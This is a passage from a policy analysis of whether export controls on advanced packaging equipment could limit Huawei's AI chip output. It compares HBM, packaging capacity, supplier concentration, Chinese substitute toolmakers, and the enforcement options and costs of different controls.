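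Packaging shows some signs of strain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip made at SMIC takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. The estimate does not separate fabrication from packaging. Bork's *China Prepares for the Next Chip Shortage* reports that Chinese companies announced packaging projects worth about 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) between May and July 2026. They may be preparing for a future shortage rather than responding to a current one.

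### What a packaging control would change

Withholding an input makes little difference at first if another input is scarcer. If, for example, Huawei had enough dies for 3 million processors a year, HBM for 300,000 and packaging lines for 600,000, it could make 300,000. It could still make 300,000 if it lost half its packaging capacity. A control on new machines would have an even slower effect, because it would leave the existing lines running. But if HBM supply later grew to cover a million processors, packaging would limit output to 600,000, and a control that stopped Huawei's partners from adding lines would begin to matter.

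That could happen within a few years. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

Packaging yield matters sooner, because failed packages use up memory too. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had received 10.4 million of the stockpiled stacks and that 80 per cent of its packages worked. The processors it had finished by the end of 2025 contained about 6.1 million stacks. If *y* is the share of packages that work, the number of 910Cs, in millions, that Huawei could still make from the stockpile is

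(10.4*y* − 6.1) ÷ 8

At a yield of 80 per cent, this comes to about 280,000 processors, compared with 150,000 at 70 per cent and 410,000 at 90 per cent. (Epoch AI's total of 430,000 910Cs is higher because smuggled HBM left part of the stockpile unused in 2025.) A measure that lowered yields, perhaps by cutting off spare parts or servicing, could therefore reduce output immediately, even if Huawei had unused packaging lines.

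Making HBM also involves packaging. At the end of 2025 CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM, about 2 per cent of the more than 250,000 DRAM wafers a month it could process that September. It had plenty of DRAM but, according to Patel and colleagues, had not yet installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM and needed time to improve its yields. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) describes a similar constraint worldwide, as memory makers struggle with TSVs, very thin dies and fine connections.

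Controls on the machines that make TSVs or stack memory would restrict China's supply of HBM, which is already scarce. Until that supply grows, controls on the machines that place finished HBM next to a processor would probably have little effect.

### What packaging cannot do

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. The German optics company Zeiss said in July 2026 that advanced packaging can improve a chip's overall performance but cannot fully replace EUV, as Kuo reports in *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (2026). Zeiss supplies the optics for ASML's EUV machines, so it has a commercial interest in this question.

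Epoch AI's figures support the claim. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin processor fits about 224 million. Huawei could fit about as many transistors as TSMC into the same footprint by stacking two layers of SMIC's logic, but they would still use more power than TSMC's, and the heat would be harder to remove. Nvidia can stack dies too, and its Feynman processor, expected in 2028, may reach the equivalent of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the process Huawei is likely to be using then.

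Huawei plans to stack logic in phone chips first and in AI processors only from 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies. A defect rate that leaves 70 per cent of small phone dies working would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. If a factory stacked dies in pairs without testing them first, about half the phone-sized stacks would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of the large ones. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) also raises doubts about the design software and heat.

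Zeiss's point means a packaging control could achieve less, because China would remain behind even with excellent packaging. But Huawei still needs packaging just as much, because it has few other ways to improve its processors without EUV.

### Who makes the machines

The next table combines three sources. Epoch AI lists the main suppliers for each step in stacking chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) gives market shares for thermocompression bonders, and Bits&Chips' *Besi's blue ocean is slowly turning redder* names several companies that already ship hybrid bonders.

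| Machine | Main foreign makers | Where they are based | Does Huawei need it for current AI processors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etcher | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Yes, for HBM and silicon interposers |
| Grinder | DISCO, Accretech | Japan | Yes, to thin memory and interposers |
| Thermocompression bonder | Hanmi, SEMES, ASMPT, Yamaha Robotics | South Korea, Singapore, Japan | Yes, for most HBM |
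| Hybrid bonder for single dies | Besi, ASMPT, SUSS, Shibaura | Netherlands, Singapore, Germany, Japan | No |
| Hybrid bonder for whole wafers | EV Group | Austria | No, but probably for stacked logic later |

Grinders are the clearest case of dependence on one country. Both main makers are based in Japan, which could restrict sales without asking another government to join. One of them, DISCO, earns more than any other maker of back-end equipment, according to Yole Group's *Semiconductor Back End Equipment Market Monitor*, although that ranking counts dicing saws and other machines as well as grinders.

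TSV etchers also come mainly from two companies, but one, Lam Research, is American and the other, Tokyo Electron, is Japanese. The US control restricts Lam's exports but not Tokyo Electron's exports from Japan. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers. The US control has probably reduced Lam's sales without keeping CXMT from getting the machines.

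Hanmi earned 71.2 per cent of the revenue from thermocompression bonders for HBM in the first three quarters of 2025. SEMES, also South Korean, earned 13.1 per cent, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics earned 5.6 per cent each. Hanmi published these figures itself, citing TechInsights. They show which bonders memory makers chose, not how many companies could supply them. *Why the takeover interest in BESI reflects a broader transformation* (Pereira, 2026) mentions several other companies that are improving their products, including Kulicke & Soffa, Hanwha Semitech, Shibaura and Toray.

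It is also unclear how much manufacturers need newer bonders. Patel and colleagues considered Hanmi's latest machines "not that instrumental" because a manufacturer could run older ones more slowly without adding much to the cost. They described the newer machines as restricted but did not say which rule restricts them, and the December 2024 US controls leave Hanmi largely free to sell them from South Korea.

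Besi leads in hybrid bonding but faces a growing number of competitors. Its chief executive told investors that many equipment makers had entered the field, including a few from China, and Raaijmakers (2026), in *Besi leads hybrid-bonding race, with twenty players chasing*, counts twenty machines in development. Canon planned to launch one in 2026, and LG aims to be ready in 2028. But the list of suppliers can make the market look less concentrated than it is. Epoch AI names both Besi and Applied Materials, but Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* says the company's system has a Besi bonder at its core, so a Chinese buyer that switched to Applied Materials would still depend on Besi.

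Besi's sales suggest that Chinese demand is rising. China's share of its revenue rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. However, Besi also sells other kinds of bonder, and some customers may be stockpiling in case governments introduce controls. Hybrid bonding is still uncommon even outside China. *Besi and ASMPT still far ahead in ever crowdier hybrid-bonding market* (Raaijmakers, 2025) quotes a Yole analyst who said that only a handful of high-end products used it.

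The machines with the fewest makers are not always the most useful to withhold. Huawei's current processors don't need hybrid bonding, but HBM needs TSVs and thin dies. Of the machines in the table, grinders and TSV etchers come closest to being both necessary for packaging and dominated by foreign suppliers. Only Japan could cut off China's supply of both, and only if the existing US control on Lam Research stays in place.

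### The case for packaging controls and the replies

Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, told The Edge Singapore that advanced packaging was one way for China to get around the restrictions because, so far, it was "a safe space that everyone invests in". CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* says Huawei began exploring stacked chips in 2022 for this reason. Supporters of packaging controls want to close that route before China relies on it for more of its production.

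Patel and colleagues made the most direct case in 2025, arguing that HBM was the bottleneck and that well-designed controls could greatly slow CXMT's conversion of DRAM lines to HBM. They wanted the controls to cover all of China, not just CXMT, because packagers such as JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to make TSVs and stack dies from CXMT's wafers. This is a good argument for restricting TSV equipment, which acts on the scarce input. It is a weaker argument for restricting bonders, since Patel and colleagues thought older bonders would be good enough.

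Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and State Department, reached a similar conclusion about the scope of controls in his congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025). He proposed restricting sales to China of every chipmaking machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, along with everything in 3B993 and 3B994. He did not single out packaging, but the 300-millimetre test, read literally, could cover TSV etchers, wafer grinders and many bonders.

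McGuire based his case partly on the fact that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The five include Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, which make machines for etching or filling TSVs. But they do not include Besi, Hanmi or DISCO, so his figure is weak evidence of who controls bonding and grinding.

A Chinese company can be very good at packaging and still rely on imported machines. Asia Times says that China's large market presence and sophisticated technology in packaging make it "relatively immune to US technology blocks". Epoch AI also calls packaging a relative strength, noting that JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience and that the Chinese flash-memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. But JCET's market share would not help it add a production line if it could not get grinders,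 and YMTC's experience is only partly relevant to Huawei, because flash memory runs cooler than processors and tolerates more defects.

Another reply is that Chinese companies already have some of the know-how. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that AMD gave Tongfu a permanent, royalty-free licence to packaging technology in 2016, which Tongfu can use for any customer at several sites, including Suzhou in China and Penang in Malaysia. The paper argues that later export controls cannot take the licence back. The licence makes Tongfu less dependent on foreign know-how, but it does not supply the machines Tongfu needs to use the technology, nor does it show that Tongfu has the methods AMD developed after 2016.

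## Whether wider packaging controls would hold, and at what cost

Tongfu and other Chinese packagers can buy some of their machines at home. Chinese toolmakers sell machines for etching TSVs and polishing wafers, and at least one customer is trying out a Chinese hybrid bonder. But these toolmakers are generally weaker in bonding, and they have only begun to ship machines that thin advanced memory. A wider control could therefore hold back some packaging steps for a few years. Governments would struggle to enforce it, because the same machines package chips for phones and cars. It could also push Chinese customers away from American suppliers sooner.

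### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Three Chinese toolmakers are adapting their fabrication technology for packaging: Naura, the country's largest; AMEC, its leading maker of etching machines; and Hwatsing, which specialises in polishing machines. *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (박, 2026) describes their progress as of September 2026.

| Machine | Maker | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TSV etcher | AMEC | On sale; the company's main packaging product |
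| Polishing machine | Hwatsing | Supplied to an HBM production line |
| Thinning machine for advanced memory | Hwatsing | First shipped in the first half of 2026 |
| Hybrid bonder for single dies | Naura | Being introduced at a customer |
| Plasma dicing machine | AMEC | Being tested by major Chinese customers |
| Hybrid bonder for whole wafers | Naura | Launched |
| Machine for filling TSVs with copper | Naura | Launched in 2026 |
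| Deposition machine for the metal under solder bumps | AMEC | Development began in the first half of 2026 |

A newly launched machine may have no buyers. A customer testing one checks whether it is accurate and reliable enough, and can still reject it. Naura says its bonder for single dies has reached the stage after testing, but the customer may not be using it for volume production.

The case for controlling TSV etchers is weaker because AMEC also makes them. If Japan stopped Tokyo Electron from selling them to CXMT, CXMT could buy from AMEC instead, though it might have to accept slower or less even etching. Grinders look harder to replace. A memory maker that received Hwatsing's new thinning machine in early 2026 would still have to prove that the machine could thin wafers evenly, without cracking them, before relying on it.

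AMEC aims to offer more than 70 per cent of the types of equipment needed for advanced packaging within five years, partly by buying other companies. The target covers product range, not quality or market share.

Sales figures also suggest that China is still far behind in advanced packaging tools. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Chinese companies had 7 per cent of the world market in 2024, up 4 percentage points since 2019. American companies had 65 per cent and Japanese companies 15 per cent. China gained most in etching and cleaning tools, because of AMEC and Naura. These figures cover fabrication machines designed for packaging, but not bonders. China lost market share in the segments that include bonders.

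Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their share of the world market understates how much Chinese customers use their machines. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts their share of all chipmaking equipment in 2023 at 3.2 per cent worldwide and 9.6 per cent in China. If the same threefold ratio held for packaging tools, their 7 per cent of the world market would be about 21 per cent of the Chinese market.

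More recent figures are higher, but they also cover all chipmaking equipment. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites a Chinese research firm's estimate that domestic machines made up about 23 per cent of Chinese companies' annual spending on new equipment and 35 per cent of the machines installed in their plants. The second figure may be higher partly because Chinese machines are cheaper. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*, citing Chinese press reports, also gives 35 per cent for the end of 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier.

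*Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, goes further on packaging, saying that China has matched foreign equipment only in simpler work such as packaging and testing chips. That is plausible for ordinary products but a poor guide to the hardest packaging steps. According to CSET, Chinese companies have 69 per cent of the world market for testers of simple analogue chips and single components, but only 5 per cent of the market for testers of complex processors, the kind an AI chip needs. They have also been losing ground in bonding.

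### How many packagers offer advanced processes

*20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) counts 20 Chinese packagers entering advanced packaging, including specialist firms and start-ups as well as the largest companies. Entering can mean anything from planning a line to shipping AI processors, so fewer than 20 probably have working production lines.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, October 2024) noted that Chinese companies had turned few of their designs for chiplets, small dies designed to work together in one package, into physical products. It also judged that ASE and Amkor had better technology than JCET and Tongfu. Some industry analysts at the time expected Chinese companies to adopt chiplet designs widely between late 2025 and late 2027.

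Huawei's two-die processors show that at least some Chinese packaging lines have moved beyond prototypes. The Jasminer X4, a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip, uses a harder technique, hybrid bonding, to stack logic on DRAM, and Whitney and colleagues call it the first commercial product to do so. However, a maker of mining chips can choose a design that suits the technique, while Huawei would have to make it work with much larger dies.

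### Why packaging machines are hard to single out

IAPS argues that the most effective equipment controls have kept a type of machine out of China altogether, as with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It is too late to do that with packaging machines. Whitney and colleagues report that China had 134 assembly, testing and packaging plants in 2021, 28 per cent of the world's total. American companies such as Intel and Onsemi have packaging plants there. Packaging generally involves features measured in micrometres rather than nanometres, so most of the machines are less specialised than those for fabrication and have more suppliers.

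BIS could try to write a technical limit that separates AI chip packaging from other packaging. For grinders, it might choose the thickness of the finished wafer, since HBM needs very thin dies. But phone makers also use stacks of thin memory dies, so the limit would restrict their suppliers. An accuracy limit for bonders would have a similar problem, because precise bonders are useful for many products. If BIS set either limit loosely enough to spare ordinary packagers, an AI chipmaker could buy machines slightly less capable than those controlled and accept lower yields or slower production.

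A control based on use avoids this problem but is harder to check. A packager might truthfully tell a supplier that a new bonder is for car chips, then take an order from Huawei a year later. US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect the plant. According to IAPS, Huawei has also got around controls on named buyers by buying lithography machines through networks of affiliated companies.

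Moving work between buildings is easier in packaging than in fabrication. Patel and colleagues described a site where one building was on the Entity List because it made advanced logic, while its neighbour could import machines because it ran older processes. A bridge for carrying wafers connected the buildings, and Patel's team doubted that the two kept their work separate. Packagers do not need a bridge, because they can send finished dies by lorry to any plant with the right machines.

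Chinese companies have also bought equipment early in case of new controls. In July 2024, the chief executives of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese chipmakers were still absorbing their purchases. CSIS inferred from this that many machines had not yet been installed. These were mainly fabrication machines, but packagers have the same reason to stockpile.

Controls on parts and servicing could affect machines that China already has. Suppose a packager owns 100 bonders and loses 10 per cent of those still working each year because it cannot repair them. It will have 90 after one year and about 73 after three. If it can get parts but not new machines, it will still have 100. In practice, a packager cut off from parts and servicing would slow the decline by stripping broken bonders for parts, hiring independent engineers or making simple components locally.

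Servicing also affects yield. Toolmakers train their customers, help install machines and diagnose faults, so losing that help can leave a plant with working machines but more defective packages. But Paul Triolo of the advisory firm Albright Stonebridge, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War*, said that after American companies pulled their staff out of Chinese plants, Chinese and Japanese rivals could still access the equipment. They could learn from it and win the next order.

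### The letters about Hua Hong

In April 2026, the Commerce Department tried a narrower approach, writing to at least a handful of suppliers to order a halt to certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The suppliers were believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, according to *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relied on two unnamed people. Reuters had reported a month earlier that Huali, a Hua Hong company, was preparing a 7-nanometre process.

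The department uses these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to tell a company that certain shipments need a licence. The requirement applies without the long process of writing a public rule, so the buyer has little time to stockpile. The MATCH Act would give Chinese companies months of warning.

The choice of plants shows how much officials have to know about individual sites. Newsmax, which carried a longer version of the report, identifies the plants as Fab 6 and Fab 8a. Huali's website lists a 28/22-nanometre process for Fab 6, which would not suggest advanced production, and does not mention Fab 8a, which was believed to be under construction. A supplier checking the company's public information might have found no reason to stop supplying either plant.

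The order could leak in several ways:

- **Other suppliers.** A letter binds the company that receives it. A competitor without one can keep selling unless another rule applies, and Reuters noted that Hua Hong might replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones.
- **Overseas subsidiaries.** Chris McGuire, the former official who proposed much broader equipment controls, said the order would work only if it also covered shipments from American toolmakers' subsidiaries abroad.
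- **Other plants.** A supplier could still ship a machine to an unnamed Hua Hong plant, which might then pass it on.

A similar letter about a packaging plant would probably be easier to get around. Hua Hong would need a great deal of time and money to move a 7-nanometre process to another factory. A chip designer could send its dies to another packager more quickly, although the new packager would have to retest the process. Officials might have to write a new letter each time the work moved.

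The letters can also lead to a broader rule. In 2022 the department sent them to Nvidia, AMD and the same three toolmakers, and later turned the restrictions into regulations for the whole industry. Under the Trump administration the letters have been fairly common, but the restrictions have not always become regulations.

### The argument that controls speed up substitution

Whitney and colleagues argued against restricting packaging tools in their 2024 report for CSIS, written before BIS did so that December. In their view, export controls lead China to remove American technology from its supply chains in two ways. It can "design out" an American product by buying an equivalent from a Chinese or other foreign company, or "design around" a whole category of controlled technology by finding another way to get the same performance. Advanced packaging is their main example of designing around,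 because it can improve AI chips without the best lithography machines.

According to this argument, American toolmakers could also lose their technical lead if they lost sales in China, because they use that revenue to pay for research. The US government would learn less about what Chinese factories buy, and a threat to withhold American machines would be less effective once China no longer needed them.

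Whitney and colleagues thought a packaging control would do particularly badly because it would cover machines with many suppliers, and because China already has a lot of packaging plants and expertise. They preferred to support American packaging, and pointed to a federal programme that was to invest $1.6 billion in research.

Some of their evidence shows Chinese progress without showing that controls caused it. They cite Document 79, a leaked Chinese plan that encouraged companies to buy domestic technology even when foreign products were better. But the Chinese leadership circulated it in the weeks before the October 2022 chip controls, so it was not a response to them, though it may have been a response to earlier American measures, such as those against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Their best example of designing out is silicon carbide wafers, which go into electric-car electronics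 and, as they acknowledge, were not directly affected by the controls.

Whitney and colleagues also found limited evidence that Chinese packagers were replacing American suppliers, and suggested that American companies had few leading positions to lose. But CSET's figures give American companies 65 per cent of the market for fabrication-type packaging tools, so they have more leverage over Chinese packagers than Whitney and colleagues assumed, and more sales to lose.

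Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which both sell equipment used in packaging, funded the work by Whitney and colleagues. Both companies would benefit if the government followed the work's advice, though that does not make the argument wrong. They also funded a second report in the series, in which Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich said that the controls had "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American chipmaking equipment.

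CSIS also published the main reply, a paper on allied export controls. It points out that China set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, three years before the measures against ZTE. One target was for domestic toolmakers to supply 30 per cent of equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes by 2025. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the main equipment controls. Research spending by the largest Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate production of solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States had not restricted that equipment.

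American toolmakers' revenue is also evidence against the most alarming version of the argument. Sales by the three largest grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. CSIS thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation, so sales could fall once Chinese customers have the machines they need.

The reply explains what the Chinese government wanted better than it explains what Chinese chipmakers did. A chipmaker loses money if a domestic machine spoils more wafers, whatever Beijing's targets are. The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) describes how chipmakers avoided Chinese machines because they were worse, while toolmakers could not improve the machines without experience in real factories. Controls helped break this cycle by giving chipmakers a reason to accept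 inferior machines. An essay in American Affairs similarly argues that without US controls, Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to depend on domestic tools.

The flash-memory maker YMTC fits both accounts. In 2019, it and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology, even though no significant US export controls applied to the company. Controls were therefore not necessary to start the effort, but YMTC acted because it feared future ones, so American policy still contributed. A more recent CSIS article, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, concludes that the controls accelerated an effort already under way.

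One more control would probably cost less than all the controls so far. Whitney and colleagues themselves doubted that relaxing the rules would restore Chinese buyers' trust. China now requires new chip production lines to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment and offers subsidies of up to 15 per cent for buying it, according to VietNamNet. These policies help Chinese toolmakers whether or not Washington restricts bonders.

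An extra control would matter most where Chinese companies still prefer foreign machines. CXMT, for example, might buy a South Korean bonder because it spoils fewer stacks. If a control blocked that purchase, a Chinese toolmaker would gain a large customer and the operating experience it lacked. The United States would have to decide whether a few years of lower Chinese HBM output justified helping that toolmaker.

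The benefit is also hard to measure. IAPS expects China to make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, so even a large percentage cut in Chinese output would be small relative to world supply. A control could matter more later if CXMT makes enough HBM to relieve the current shortage. Kevin Xu, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, set a lower bar for success, saying it might be enough to make Huawei spend its time recreating technology that others already have.

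### Comparing the options

A wider policy could take several forms, and they differ mainly in what a supplier has to check.

| Option | What the supplier checks | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence for a type of packaging machine throughout China | The machine | Buy from a Chinese maker or a country that has not joined |
| Restrict supplies to plants that package advanced AI chips | What the plant packages | Hide the work or move it to another plant |
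| Put more packagers on the Entity List | The buyer and, in some cases, its owners | Use another packager or an unlisted subsidiary |
| Tighten the rules on HBM | The memory and the package around it | Smuggle HBM or make it in China |
| Restrict parts and servicing | Where the machine is and who uses it | Stockpile parts or use another repair company |

Countrywide controls are the easiest to enforce because they work even if a Chinese buyer lies about its plans or passes the machine to another company. They are also the most expensive, since suppliers lose customers that package washing-machine chips along with those that package AI processors. They make sense only for a machine that China badly needs and cannot soon make. A grinder for very thin memory wafers is the most plausible candidate, but a US control would have little effect unless Japan joined.

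BIS could add one type of grinder to the countrywide list without restricting every packaging tool, because it separately lists machines that are restricted only for certain buyers or uses, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains.

An end-use control would do less harm to ordinary trade. BIS could narrow the packaging exclusion in its existing controls so that it no longer covers plants that join logic dies to HBM above a certain performance level. American firms could still supply equipment for packaging phone chips. But the control would depend on suppliers knowing what happens inside the plant, and the allied governments have no equivalent power for commercial chips.

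Listing JCET, Tongfu or Huatian would give exporters a clear name to look for, but 20 Chinese packagers are entering advanced packaging, so Huawei could turn to others. Lithography controls have had the same problem. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese companies aggressively buying machines that the rules bar only certain firms from buying, and says that ASML sold most of its immersion lithography machines to China in 2024. Listing a large packager would also disrupt foreign companies that use it for ordinary chips. And unless BIS changed the exemptions in its Footnote 5 rule, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell bonders to the listed packagers.

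Tighter HBM rules would target the input that is scarcest now, and officials would have only three major foreign makers to watch. Measuring the memory inside a package against the area of the stacks, rather than the area of the package, would help. In the earlier example of four removable stacks, this would raise the density from about 0.9, which is below the limit of 2, to 8. BIS would also have to remove the exemption for memory in a processor, at least when the package contained a lot of HBM, and foreign chipmakers would lose some sales that are now legal. The benefit of tighter rules would shrink as CXMT's output grew.

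Restrictions on parts and servicing could work fastest, because they affect existing lines. They would be most useful against complex machines whose makers supply most of the spare parts, and least useful where independent companies can do the repairs. But each time a supplier withdrew, the packager would have another reason to buy a Chinese machine next, and this leverage lasts only while the foreign machines are still running.
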